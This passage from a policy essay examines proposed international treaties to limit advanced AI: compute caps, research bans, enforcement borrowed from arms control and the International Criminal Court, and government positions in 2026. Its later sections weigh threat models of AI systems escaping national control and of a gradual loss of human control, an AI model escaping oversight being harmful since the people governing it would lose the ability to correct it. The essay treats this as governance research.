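OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives continued human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes their two principles in a piece of the same title. They say that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

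That is fair if the companies themselves decide whether their safeguards are good enough. If an independent body decided, the proposal would be a licensing system, and limits that rise as safety improves are normal in licensing. Either way, the proposal doesn't ban superintelligence. OpenAI expects to build it, while Scher and his colleagues want nobody to build it until researchers have solved the safety problems, and they think that could take decades.

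Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because such training can make a model much better at writing software or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

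Negotiators could reduce the problem by also limiting the computing used for later training, as the Scher draft does. An agency could keep the test text secret so that a company could not prepare its model for it. But perplexity would remain a poor measure of how intelligent AI is "relative to people", since language models are already better than people at predicting text. A treaty could more safely use perplexity as one reason to stop a training run than as the definition of what is illegal.

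Companies have also begun to restrain themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones. A company can abandon such a policy whenever a competitor gets ahead, which is one reason to want a treaty.

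### Enforcement against people and companies

Most proposals for enforcing an AI treaty borrow from arms control, where inspectors check what governments do. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, argues that this model is too narrow because private companies do most AI development. Pearce recommends also learning from the International Criminal Court, because it enforces duties on individuals.

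He finds two of its rules particularly useful. First, the Court leaves cases to national authorities that are genuinely dealing with them. An AI treaty could do the same, with an international body to step in when countries protect their own companies. Second, the Court's member states must help it collect evidence and arrest suspects. An AI treaty would need similar duties because a banned project might have its chips in one country, its engineers in another and its headquarters in a third.

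Pearce prefers penalties like those in the EU's AI Act to prosecuting AI developers at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC cannot try companies, and he thinks it politically unlikely that states would give an international criminal court power over AI development. He also wants to prevent a company that breaks the rules in one country from profiting in another.

His argument supports prosecution as an addition to arms control, but not as a replacement for it. The ICC has no inspectors to visit sites before a crime takes place, and a ban on dangerous training needs inspectors more than judges. But prosecution would make inspection more effective, because an engineer who might go to prison has a personal reason to refuse illegal work. Scher and colleagues would have each country punish banned research under its own law. In a footnote, they suggest that states might also extend the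 definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence.

### Objections to a ban

Many people doubt that states would keep such a promise. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 leading chips and probably feasible to find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. At the efficiency they assume, 1,000 hidden H100 chips could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A government could therefore secretly break the rule quite easily, but it would struggle to secretly overtake today's leading models unless its researchers also found much better methods. The treaty's success would depend heavily on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the location of chips.

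Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. The argument for restraint depends on what leaders believe. If both sides think the winner of a race would probably die along with the loser, neither gains by cheating on a ban, and inspections only have to reassure them. If one side thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous, it will be tempted to cheat.

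The restrictions on research are the most troubling part of the Scher draft, and its commentary concedes that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea". The commentary cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates free speech. A ban on AI research would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does, because millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The compute limits may not last without some restriction on research, but restricting a few named methods would be easier to justify than restricting everything that makes general-purpose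 systems more capable.

Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. Two governments would approve training methods, watch researchers and perhaps be able to switch off other countries' chips remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong reply if the system obeys its makers, but it doesn't justify giving only two governments control of the council. A larger council and independent courts would make abuse harder, though they would also slow decisions.

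Other lawyers doubt that a new treaty is necessary. Just Security calls most international rules "sufficiently general or flexible" to cover new technology, but accepts that some subjects, such as radio broadcasting, have their own rules. The no-harm rule may require a government to stop a dangerous training run, but it sets no limit on the size of a run and gives foreign inspectors no right to inspect one. Governments could settle both points in a treaty, and a court could then use the treaty to decide how much care a state owes.

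*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) discusses whether international law should govern AI at all, and mentions concerns ranging from school homework to nuclear war. The case for a treaty is strongest for existential and catastrophic harm, because countries can deal with homework by themselves but not with a system that could escape from any country and harm all the others.

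### Where governments stood in September 2026

World leaders discussed advanced AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026 but did not agree to ban it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes the week on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

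Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council. They asked for international co-operation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Several heads of state issued a joint *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* that month.

A declaration that AI must stay under human control could supply the aim of a framework convention, but it does not commit anyone to limiting training. Trump's position is the larger obstacle, because the Scher draft cannot work without the United States. China wants an international institution, but that is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into its data centres.

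Campaigners disagree about how much to ask for. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an outright prohibition. Aguirre asks every country to license AI development, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement. He also wants countries to bar non-compliant companies from their markets. Countries could do this without an agreement with the United States or China, and if enough countries with large markets did so, it would achieve much of what Pearce wants without an international court.

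UN Secretary-General António Guterres is stepping down after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical. A Secretary-General can put a treaty on the agenda but cannot make the United States negotiate one.

### The risk that does not materialise

If a company trains a system despite written warnings that it may escape, and nothing happens, a ban based on computing power gives the clearest answer of any category as to whether the company broke the law. If the limit is 10^24 operations and the training run takes 10^25, the company breaks the law once it passes the limit, and nobody has to find out what the managers knew or whether the system could have escaped. The drawback is that a company with a safe system would be just as guilty, unless it had obtained an exception.

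If the run takes only 5 × 10^23 operations, it is lawful with the inspectors' consent. The inspectors would see the training code and data but might never see the engineers' warnings. The Scher draft helps by protecting anyone who reports a serious risk of human extinction, even if the company has not exceeded a limit.

### The gradual loss of control

A ban on training would do little to stop banks, armies, ministries and power companies from handing their decisions to AI over several years, because they could use existing models, which the Scher draft is designed to let people keep running. The ban might slow the process, since models that stop improving can take over fewer jobs, but competition would still push each organisation to use what was available.

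Chesterman's red line against uncontrollable systems would not apply either, as long as engineers could switch off each model. A framework convention could do more, because states could add a protocol requiring periodic tests of whether essential services can run without AI.
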